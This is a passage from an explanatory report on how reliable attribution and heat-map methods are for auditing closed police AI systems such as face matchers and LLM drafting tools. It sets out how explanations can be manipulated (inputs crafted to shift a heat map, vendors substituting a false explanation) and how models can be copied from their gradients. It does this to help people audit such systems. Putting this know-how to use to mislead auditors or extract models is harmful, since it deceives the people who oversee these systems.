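Several newer methods also work from outputs alone. *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) extends GEEX to any type of input, including text, and shows that its estimates equal the Shapley values on average. *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to restrict the estimated gradient to realistic changes, so the result doesn't depend on how the model responds to noise it would never receive in practice. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla) trains a separate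 model to produce attributions, so explaining a new input no longer takes a long series of queries.

Buyers should check whether a "black-box" method needs access to the model's internals. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) has "Black Box Attributions" in its subtitle, but training its explainer requires back-propagating through the classifier, which buyers can't do with a closed product.

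### Do repeated runs agree?

Methods that randomly change the input can give a different answer each time they run. Warnecke and colleagues measured this in 2019 on their four security systems. They ran each of six methods three times on the same inputs and compared the ten features with the highest attributions, or the top 50 for the detector with the largest inputs. LIME and LEMNA were allowed 500 altered copies of each input.

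| Method | Score left after deleting top features (lower is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per PDF file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 1 | 0.000054 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1 | 0.0000017 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 1 | 0.0000078 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.028 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 | 2.6 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 | 0.43 |

The first two columns of figures are averages over the four systems. The times are for the malicious-PDF detector, where the white-box methods could process the whole dataset in one batch. As with the earlier timings, the times for LIME, LEMNA and SHAP exclude the time spent on the altered copies.

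The white-box methods gave identical results every time. For the perturbation methods, fewer than half of the top features overlapped between runs on every system. The small budget is a plausible cause for the largest Android detector, where LIME's overlap was only 0.04 with 500 copies and up to 520,000 input parts. But LIME's overlap was still only 0.446 on the PDF detector, which has just 135 features.

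Fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, would make the runs agree but only hide the problem, because another expert using a different seed could still get different features. A better precaution is to repeat the analysis with several seeds, increase the number of queries until the leading features stop changing, and report both steps.

Repeatability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The plain gradient gave the same result every time, but it was slightly worse than LIME at finding the features that affected the score.

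### Imitating the closed model

Warnecke and colleagues also tried to compensate for the missing parameters by training surrogate models. They recorded each original detector's outputs for many inputs, trained new networks to reproduce those outputs, and applied LRP to the new networks. The originals had two hidden layers, and the surrogates had one, two or three.

About 70% of the surrogate's top ten features were also in the original's top ten for the Android detector with manually designed features, and about 55% were for the PDF detector. Warnecke and colleagues consider these results better than those of the black-box methods and call surrogates a good alternative, provided the user can make unlimited queries.

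Getting seven features out of ten right is useful to someone looking for general weaknesses in a detector, but it is much weaker evidence about why the detector flagged a particular file. On average, three of the ten features are wrong, and nobody can tell which three without the original network. Training several surrogates doesn't solve this. The Android surrogates overlapped with one another by about 0.85, more than with the original, so they shared some of their mistakes. Even a surrogate that copied every output could have different LRP scores, because the scores depend on how the network is built, which queries can't determine.

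An expert can still use a surrogate to choose what to test. Suppose a surrogate for a face matcher points to a shadow under the chin. The expert can lighten the shadow and submit the edited photograph to the real system. If the similarity falls from 0.65 to 0.40, the expert has learned from two queries that the edit affects the real system's score. The edit may have changed more than the shadow, so the expert should try several versions and make similar edits elsewhere in the photograph for comparison.

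Such a test explains the score but doesn't show whether it was right. Idé and Abe prove a version of this for LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients, whose attributions don't depend on the true value. If a model predicts 5, the attributions are the same whether the true value is 5 or 2. A heat map for a false match can therefore look just like one for a correct match.

### Closed language models

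The simplest query-only method for text is leave-one-out applied to whole sentences, which takes N + 1 calls for a prompt with N sentences. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.8 to "true" and 0.2 to "false". The log-odds, the logarithm of their ratio, are 1.39. If removing a sentence makes both probabilities 0.5, the log-odds fall to 0 and the sentence gets an attribution of 1.39.

The calculation requires probabilities, which only some vendors provide. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of *Surrogate Fidelity* because these models return no log-probabilities. Even the models they included listed only the 19 most likely tokens. When a model was nearly certain of one answer, the other answer could drop off the list, so attributions were missing where the model was most confident.

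If a system doesn't return probabilities, a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) uses this approach for a different task, identifying whether a model wrote a text. With 100 repetitions, the typical error for a probability near 0.5 is about five percentage points. At that precision, explaining one word of a drafted report by leave-one-out on a 40-sentence transcript would take 4,100 calls. A word that never appears in the sample gets an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is undefined.

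An open model could stand in for the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested this with eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that another model's scores predict. The median r² was 0.718 for the answers, 0.451 for leave-one-out attributions by sentence, and 0.168 for leave-one-out attributions by word. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because repeated runs of the same model agreed almost perfectly.

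Agreement was higher on scores (0.718) than on attributions (0.451), partly because it is easy to agree on whether an answer is true or false. Among questions with the same correct answer, agreement on scores fell to 0.498 for "true" and 0.407 for "false", close to the 0.451 for attributions. But an r² of 0.451 still leaves more than half the variation in attributions unexplained. Attention patterns were very similar across open models, with a median r² of 0.904, yet they predicted almost nothing about the direction in which a sentence pushed another model's answer.

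An open model is much better on some questions than on average at identifying the sentence that most influenced a closed model. When Qwen 2.5-14B's answer rested strongly on one sentence, that sentence was also the most influential in the passage for GPT-4o 82% of the time, against 47% for the remaining questions. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right in 63% of the favourable cases. An investigator can pick out these cases using the open model alone, and its reliance on one sentence is a much better guide than its confidence.

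It is harder to recover what caused a closed model's mistakes. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer as the closed model, their top sentences matched in 66–80% of the favourable cases, but the match fell to 40–49% when Qwen answered correctly. So an open model that doesn't repeat a drafting tool's mistake is a poor guide to what caused that mistake.

Attributions recovered from queries can also change over time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite returned identical results in five repeat runs, but the attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from two months earlier, evidently because the model behind the interface had changed. A police force that wants to explain an old output therefore needs the vendor to keep the version that produced it. It also has to assume that the vendor's system treats test queries like ordinary ones.

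*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of a model's prompts and responses. The method trains a surrogate to distinguish genuine prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones, then trains a second network to select the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the response. Once trained, the second network needs one forward pass per explanation and no further calls to the closed model.

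The method never checks whether removing a sentence would have changed this particular response, and Rezaee and colleagues describe it as observational rather than causal. If a report includes a sentence about a man running away, the method may point to "he took off" in the transcript because such sentences usually occur together. That could help an officer check the report, but it doesn't establish that the model relied on those words.

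*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (September 2026) uses a stand-in model for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, traces the actions of an agent running on the closed GPT-4.1 back to earlier steps in the agent's record. The main test has 1,041 questions. An investigator would need the agent's full history but no log-probabilities from the closed model. As with other stand-ins, the calculation takes place in a model that did not choose the action.

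### Face matches

Face matching suits query-only methods better, because the output is a single similarity score. In Zhang and Günther's test, CorrRISE nearly equalled the best gradient method using 500 masks per pair. It needs the score itself, because most masks would not change a bare "match" result.

More queries don't guarantee a better map. Each xFace map takes 2,260 forward passes, yet *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* reports that for some photographs the maps did no better than chance in the insertion and deletion tests. If each pass were a two-second search, one map would take about 75 minutes.

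*Found in Translation* (2025) masks recognisable regions of the face, such as the eyes, and measures how the similarity score changes. This takes far fewer queries than using thousands of random masks, and the results are easier to describe. But the researchers also found that changing one patch can alter how the network processes the whole face. If covering the nose lowers the score, the cause may be the missing nose or the unnatural block in its place. Covering the region in several ways, such as with blur, skin colour and another person's nose, would help to distinguish these causes.

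In a retrospective search, searching with one masked copy of the photograph can return scores for the whole candidate list, so 500 searches could produce maps for up to 200 candidates. But candidates drop off the list when their scores fall below the threshold, so scores go missing for the masks that hide something important. The software may also fail to find a face in a heavily masked photograph and return no scores. A force would therefore do better with a function that compares two chosen photographs and always returns their similarity, to several decimal places and without a threshold.

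## Can the heat maps be trusted once access is granted?

An expert who has the weights can run every method described so far, get the same map each time, and still be wrong about why the system gave its answer. Heat maps have exposed faults in image classifiers. But some methods produce nearly the same map regardless of what the network's last layers have learned, and even a correctly calculated attribution can't be used to answer every question people have about a system. How far a map can be trusted depends on the method, the question, and whether someone has tested the map by changing the input and running the system again.

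### The classifier that recognised horses by a watermark

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small patterns in an image as statistics. Both were very accurate on categories such as "horse".

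The researchers then used LRP to explain individual horse pictures. The deep network's map was warm over the horse and rider, while the Fisher classifier's map was warmest in the lower left corner, over a small tag naming the photograph's source. They checked the collection and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier had learned to treat the tag as a sign of a horse, and nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

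Two edits confirmed this. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher classifier's decision but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher classifier's output from "car" to "horse". Anyone who could query the classifier could have made these edits, but the heat map suggested which of countless possible edits was worth trying.

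Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar heat maps across a whole dataset. For the Fisher classifier's horse pictures it found four groups: horse and rider, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. The program also exposed a fault in the deep network. The software padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by that padding. The researchers had already looked through individual maps for all 20 categories without spotting this. A police force that examines the map for one disputed match could miss a similar fault, which might only become visible in maps from hundreds of searches.

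These are showcase examples, so we can't tell from them how often a suspicious warm patch turns out to be harmless. But they strongly support using heat maps to look for faults, as long as someone then tests the suspected faults.

### Scrambling the weights

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and recalculating the heat map after each step. Their networks ranged from small classifiers of handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs.

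The small network shows what can go wrong. Suppose scrambling its last layer turns y = h1 − h2 into y = 0.5·h1 − 2·h2. At (3, 1), the output falls from 5 to −0.5, and the attributions change as follows:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (−1, 2.5) |
| Guided back-propagation | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Positive-contributions rule | (4.29, 0.71) | (−0.43, −0.07) |

The gradient for x1 changes sign. Guided back-propagation drops the negative signal through h2 in both cases, so x1 still scores twice as much as x2. Since software usually rescales the scores before colouring them, the two guided maps would look identical. The positive-contributions rule divides the score 6 to 1 in both cases, and only the sign of the score changes.

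Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomized. Maps from guided back-propagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even after every layer was randomized. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that part of this result came from a bug, which had kept the guided maps the same when the early layers were randomized. But after they fixed it, the guided maps were still identical when they randomized the last layer, which determines the network's final answer.

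In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random. Both methods multiply by the input or its difference from a baseline, so the shape of the picture stays visible whatever the network does. But the signs of the scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost at once, a change that someone judging by eye would probably miss.

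In the same paper's second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels so that they no longer matched the images, then trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. Guided back-propagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

The guided maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using a neural network. A map can therefore look convincing because it traces outlines, whether or not they affected the decision.

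### Why some relevance rules ignore the last layers

Sixt and colleagues explained mathematically why the positive-contributions rule fails. At every layer, this rule divides a unit's relevance into positive shares that add up to 1. Repeating the division blends the shares until the result hardly depends on where the relevance started.

Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second. The second passes on 40% and 60%. The share that ends up at the first unit is:

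| Layers passed | All relevance starts at the first unit | All relevance starts at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |

After ten layers, the two results differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. In a real network, the backward pass starts in different places for "handgun" and "banana", but the two maps can end up with the same pattern. Negative numbers prevent this because they allow signals to cancel.

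The researchers tested this on 200 photographs with two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For the rules that blend relevance, the map for the correct category was almost identical to the map for a randomly chosen one. When the researchers started the backward pass from unrelated random signals, most modified rules, including the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1, turned them into signals with almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.99). The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT did not fail this way. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and it did fail when the researchers removed that feature.

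Sixt and colleagues found that using the basic rule in the last layers and other rules in the earlier ones helps only partly. The last layers can then brighten or dim whole regions of the map, but they can't change the details within a region. An expert needs those details to tell whether a detector responded to the trigger or the trigger finger.

### Disputes over the randomisation tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that these tests are a poor way to rank methods. Five of the six helped invent LRP, so they have a stake in the answer, but their objections are sound. One is that a map of random noise would pass easily because it has nothing in common with any other map. Gradient maps are noisy, which raises their scores somewhat.

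Scrambling the last layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights in the later layers can make the lake affect the output, so a good map should leave it blank before and after the scrambling. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have shortcuts that carry activations past the scrambled layer. ResNet-34's scores for 1,000 categories remained clearly correlated with the original scores after the scrambling, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

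Binder and colleagues covered parts of photographs with blurred patches and checked how well each method predicted the effect. Guided back-propagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

That success doesn't make guided back-propagation suitable for explaining why a network chose one category over another. Sixt and colleagues point out that the usual test photographs contain only one category of object. Covering the object lowers the network's score, so a method that always highlights the object does well, even if it would draw the same map for every category. *Grad-CAM*'s photograph exposed the problem because it contained both a cat and a dog.

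Results can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects and trained each network to label only one of them. Plain and guided back-propagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, so both passed. Because these networks had learned different tasks from the start, their early layers probably differed too. Guided maps may therefore show what a network has learned to look for without showing which output it led to. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that such maps represent the input information the network uses, and that people shouldn't read them as scores for each pixel.

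Methods that leave the gradient unmodified have a better record. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the heat maps from all the unmodified methods it tested changed when the network's weights were scrambled, as did those from DeepLIFT.

Researchers have since changed the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise and another that avoids the biased similarity measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the original procedure but drops the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised.

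A recent use of the test shows why the details matter. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a detector of crop diseases, using 40 images of apple plants. These are the rank correlations with the original map, where 1 means the same ranking of pixels:

| Layers scrambled | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

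Scrambling a network's early layers changes SmoothGrad's heat maps much more than scrambling its last layers does. Someone who scrambled the whole network and looked only at the final heat map could miss this weakness.

Whether a map passes the scrambling test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which studies medical images, describes a map that hardly changed by one measure, keeping a cosine similarity of 0.963 after the whole network was scrambled. But the most important tenth of its patches overlapped with the original's by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. A vendor that reports a pass should therefore have to say which layers it scrambled and how it compared the maps.

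### Networks with known workings

For most networks, nobody knows what the correct heat map looks like. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by hand-setting the weights of LSTMs, which are networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a memory of what they have read.

One task was to decide whether a string contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", possibly with other letters in between. The string "aacb" qualifies because an "a" comes before the "b". Both copies of "a" and the "b" matter, and the "c" does not. Hao built one network that counts letters and another that moves between a fixed set of states, and both always answer correctly.

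To compare methods, Hao repeatedly removed the letter with the highest score until the string no longer qualified. A good method should need to remove only a few letters. The average share removed was:

| Method | Counting network | State network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
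| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counting network but did hardly better than chance on the state network. The gradient, gradient times input and LRP assigned credit only to the last letter there. Occlusion, which needs no internal access, was the only method that did reasonably well on both networks.

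Another network predicted which closing bracket should come next. Its internal functions were so saturated that all the gradient methods gave every symbol a score of zero, but LRP found the matching bracket. Each of the five methods failed on at least one of Hao's four networks.

Hao pushed many of the networks' internal functions to their extremes, which training may not do, so the failure rates don't carry over to commercial software. But the results do undermine the common reassurance that a method is reliable because it worked on another network. An expert who has all of a face matcher's weights may still not know whether the method handles that kind of calculation well.

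### Questions that an attribution cannot answer

Some failures have nothing to do with noise or faulty rules. Take three functions of a single input, all of which are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2:

- The first rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays level.
- The third rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls, reaching 1 at x = 2.

With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 1 in all three cases, because completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output. Yet if x rises slightly above 2 and each function continues as before, the first output rises, the second stays the same and the third falls. The attribution of 1 is correct in each case, but nobody can tell from it which of these will happen.

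Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes someone is asking about, as a black image normally does. The second is that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, as ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size do.

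Suppose an expert uses an attribution to decide whether an output rises or falls as one input increases. Call the procedure's success rate on rising models its sensitivity and its success rate on falling models its specificity, taking the worst case for each. The theorem then states:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, which reaches this limit, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result. The same is true when the question is whether the output depends on an input at all within a certain range.

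A guarantee has to cover the worst case, but the network an expert examines may be far from that case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests were about single pixels, though, and questions about a whole region, such as a scar or a watermark, might be easier to answer.

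Plain gradients are guaranteed to show correctly whether the output is sensitive to an input, provided the change is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. This procedure needs only black-box access, never raises a false alarm, and detects a real effect more than 90% of the time.

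*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that attribution methods fail when people use them to answer questions they weren't designed for. Integrated gradients can divide the difference between a match score and the score for a blank image among the pixels, but it can't show whether the faces would still match without a scar on the person's cheek. To find that out, someone has to edit out the scar and compare the faces again. An expert should therefore write down the question before choosing a method.

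### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues report that 84% of the practitioners they interviewed had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds that practitioners facing such conflicts have little concrete evidence for deciding which explanation to trust, if any. It proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more. This may reduce confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

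Two heat maps of the same decision may differ because their methods measure different things, such as sensitivity and contribution, because they use different baselines, or because one method ignores the last layers. Before treating the maps as conflicting explanations, an expert should check that they measure the same thing.

Retraining can also produce disagreement. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate networks may differ in which one they rely on more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful (matching each network's reliance on the inputs), stable (the same for both networks) and complete (ranking every pair of inputs). The proof has been checked by computer in the language Lean. Neighbouring pixels often carry similar information, so a vendor's update could change which part of a face appears most important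 without changing the software's accuracy.

Running the same method again doesn't settle a disagreement over heat maps. Methods that use the network's weights normally give the same map every time, which lets a second expert check the calculation. But a repeatable map doesn't necessarily explain the network's output, because an edge detector also draws the same outline every time without using the network.

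### Changing the map without changing the decision

Tiny changes to a photograph can move the warm areas of a heat map without changing the network's answer. Ghorbani and colleagues demonstrated this in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) by searching for such changes. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), a review, describes their results for plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. The changes were imperceptible, yet the maps shifted to parts of the pictures that no person would consider important.

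The same thing can happen in the small network. Moving from (2.01, 2) to (2, 2.01) switches h2 off and changes the gradient from (1, 2) to (2, 1), but the output is 6.01 at both points. In a photograph, invisible changes to thousands of pixels can together switch many units on or off. The review compares this to moving along a border between two categories without crossing it.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* cautions that its results don't make explanations meaningless or prove that the methods are broken. Both gradients in the small network are correct, because the network responds differently at the two points. The problem arises when someone reads one map as a lasting explanation of why two faces matched.

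This puts evidence at risk, because someone who can compute with a model could prepare a photograph that gets the expected match but an innocent-looking map. Even without bad intent, compressing or resizing a file changes its pixels slightly. An expert should explain the exact file that the system processed, then repeat the analysis on slightly altered copies. If the main regions move, the expert should say so in the report. A vendor could also alter the model to produce misleading explanations, which checks on the photograph would not reveal.

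### Faithfulness tests for language models

For language models, researchers usually test attributions by removing the highest-scoring words, or keeping only those, and measuring the effect on the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly, with two conditions. The attributions must predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance. The model must also be able to handle the kind of text those changes produce, for example because it saw masked words during training.

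Both main families of attribution methods fall short of this standard. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, but people usually want to know what happens when a whole word is removed. Perturbation methods remove whole words, but the resulting texts are often unlike any the model was trained on. A large change in the output may then reflect the strangeness of the text more than the importance of the missing word.

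Softer tests are meant to avoid this problem by keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in these tests. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Both rank the words the same way and in the same proportions, but the test keeps an average of 1.8 words using the first method's scores and only 1.2 using the second's. The first method can therefore look better at preserving the answer simply because the test keeps more of the text.

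Their correction raises every score s to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same average share π of the m words:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

For example, α = ½ turns scores of 0.25 and 0.81 into 0.5 and 0.9 and raises their average from 0.53 to 0.70. Repeating the test with different values of π shows whether a method finds a few decisive words or a broader range of evidence.

Huang and Chan compared methods on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. Their own gradient-based method did well when the test removed important words, but no method dominated when the test kept them. They also distinguish tests that let the model redirect its attention after words disappear from tests that hold its attention fixed. These measure different things, so a method could do well on one and badly on the other.

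A heat map can also score well but miss important words. When *DMDIntel* (2026) masked the words that integrated gradients ranked highest in a collection of hate speech, accuracy fell sharply. Yet the method concentrated on a few toxic words and missed others that mattered because of their context. If a witness's statement said "he never hit me", a map that highlighted "hit" but not "never" could mislead an investigator.

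The field still has no standard measure of faithfulness. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies four different faithfulness measures to six models, using seven prompts. A claim that a method is "faithful" therefore means little unless it specifies the model, the kind of text and the test. For a drafting tool, the most useful evidence would be a test on that tool's own model, using transcripts like the ones police record.

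### What police officers do with explanations

Even a sound explanation may not change what an officer does. In *"Just like I thought"*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested this with Dutch police officers, using a realistic mock-up of a predictive-policing system. They varied whether the system's recommendation agreed with the officers' professional judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that confirmed what they already thought, and the explanations had no detectable effect on their trust.

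This reluctance to defer to the software can protect people when the software is wrong and the officer is right, but not when a false match fits the officer's existing suspicion. That is when officers would most need an explanation that prompts them to look again.

Officers also have to read the explanation correctly. In *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024) found that Dutch police employees who use a text classifier could misread parts of its explanations, and cared more about whether an explanation was useful and easy to use than about understanding the model. A force that wants to show officers heat maps of face matches should first test whether they understand that a highlighted region raised the match score but doesn't prove that the faces belong to the same person. This study, which concerned text, doesn't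 show whether they would, and neither does the one on predictive policing.

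## Why do vendors withhold parameters, and can their own explanations be relied on?

Anyone who has a model's parameters can run it without paying, so a vendor that hands them over gives away its product. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) accepts this as a valid reason for secrecy and adds two more. People can game a model more easily if they know how it works, and a model can leak information about its training data.

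Both of these apply to police software. For example, someone trying to avoid a match could use FAME's calculation to alter a photograph so that the match score falls. Secrecy makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because an outsider can estimate gradients by querying the system.

The privacy risk is real but varies between attacks. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, attackers tried to work out which pictures a network had trained on. With a limit of one wrong identification per 1,000 pictures outside the training set, they identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the pictures inside it. Part of that success came from repeated queries rather than the explanations, and some attacks in another study did hardly better than chance. Still, a vendor that trained its software on photographs of identifiable people has grounds for caution.

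### How gradients give a model away

A vendor could keep its weights secret and return only gradients, but enough gradients reveal the model. In the small network, if x2 stays at 1 while x1 rises from −3 to 3, the gradient is (0, 0) until x1 passes −0.5, then (2, 1) until x1 passes 1, and (1, 2) after that. Each change in the gradient equals a hidden unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight, which is (2, 1) for h1 and (−1, 1) for h2.

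A copier can find the jumps quickly by comparing the gradients at the two ends and the middle of the line, keeping a half where the gradient changes, and repeating. The copier can't tell from the jumps on which side of its switching point each unit is active. For example, −ReLU(x1 − x2) and −ReLU(x2 − x1) both produce the second jump. The copier can identify the true combination from the output at (3, 1), which is 5, because the other three combinations give 7, 0 and −2.

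Milli and colleagues prove that this approach produces a network with the same outputs if the original has one hidden layer of ReLU units, no biases, and no unit whose input weights are a weighted sum of the other units' input weights. The copier must also be able to get the exact output and gradient for any input. For h hidden units, the number of queries grows in proportion to h·log h, regardless of how many values each input contains. A copier who can get only outputs needs more queries, by a factor of roughly the number of values in each input.

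No such proof covers deep networks, but someone copying a model can train a new network to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. The last row of the table comes from a later study that Oksuz and colleagues review, and the other rows come from Milli and colleagues.

| Network copied | Queries with gradients | Queries without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
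| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network, small photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
| Deep network, small photographs, copier has no photographs of its own | 2.5 million | 20 million |

The last row gives the number of queries needed for a copy with 81% accuracy. Milli and colleagues found that gradients cut the number of queries by a factor of about ten for two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad gave almost no protection. Gradients helped very little when the copier used a ResNet-18 to imitate a VGG11, so not knowing the network's design sometimes made copying harder.

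These results justify refusing to offer the public unlimited gradients, but they are a weaker reason to refuse an expert who needs a few maps. An integrated-gradients map with 300 steps takes 300 gradients, while the copier in the last row needed more than 8,000 times as many. At one query per second, that attack would take 29 days, so a vendor that counted queries would have time to notice. The gap in query counts is much smaller for simple networks. Also, none of these experiments copied a face matcher, and a copier might learn more from a face matcher's long embeddings than from a choice between ten categories.

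### The vendor draws the map

Vendors usually compromise by calculating the heat map themselves and giving the customer only the picture. This is easy because, as Warnecke and colleagues point out, the same system often computes both predictions and explanations, so the network is already available.

A heat map can still reveal information about the network and the image it explains. In one study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, copies of image networks were 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points more accurate when they were made using explanations as well as predictions. Another study used heat maps to improve reconstructions of the images they explained. A police force that releases a heat map but withholds the photograph may therefore reveal more of the face than it intends.

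The larger problem is that the customer has to trust the vendor's picture. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote service to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it was because of their white shoes. The person turned away is in fact wearing white shoes, so nothing in the exchange exposes the lie.

A company can automatically produce a misleading explanation for a biased decision. It makes the decision with a biased model, then finds a second model that uses only permitted information and reaches the same decision for that person, and explains the second model instead. Such a model is easy to find because, for any one person, half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on the permitted information give the required answer. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single decision and its explanation can never reveal the substitution.

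Comparing two answers can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer turns someone away for wearing white shoes, then admits someone else who also wears them and is identical in every other respect he is allowed to consider, his stated reason was false. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often such contradictions occur in 30 small neural networks that rated bank customers as good or bad credit risks. They took real customer profiles and swapped in other customers' values for four attributes, which were employment, combined sex and marital status, age, and foreign status. Swapping all four changed the rating in 4.25% of cases, while swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

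At those rates, a tester would need about 107 pairs for a 99% chance of finding a contradiction in the first case, and about 1,700 in the second. The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance. Finding no contradiction doesn't prove that the company is honest. The company can also block customers who send too many queries.

Similarity scores make some false explanations much easier to catch than yes-or-no decisions do. Suppose the small network's vendor reports a gradient of (2, 1) at (3, 1) to make x1 look more important than it is. A customer can detect this with one extra query. If that gradient were correct, raising x1 by 0.1 would raise the output to 5.2, but the output rises to only 5.1.

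A police force can't use queries to detect whether a vendor has reported false scores for most relevance methods, because two networks with identical outputs can have different scores. A force that has to rely on the vendor's attribution maps should therefore ask for a method whose results it can test with its own queries, such as gradients or occlusion.

### Models built to look innocent

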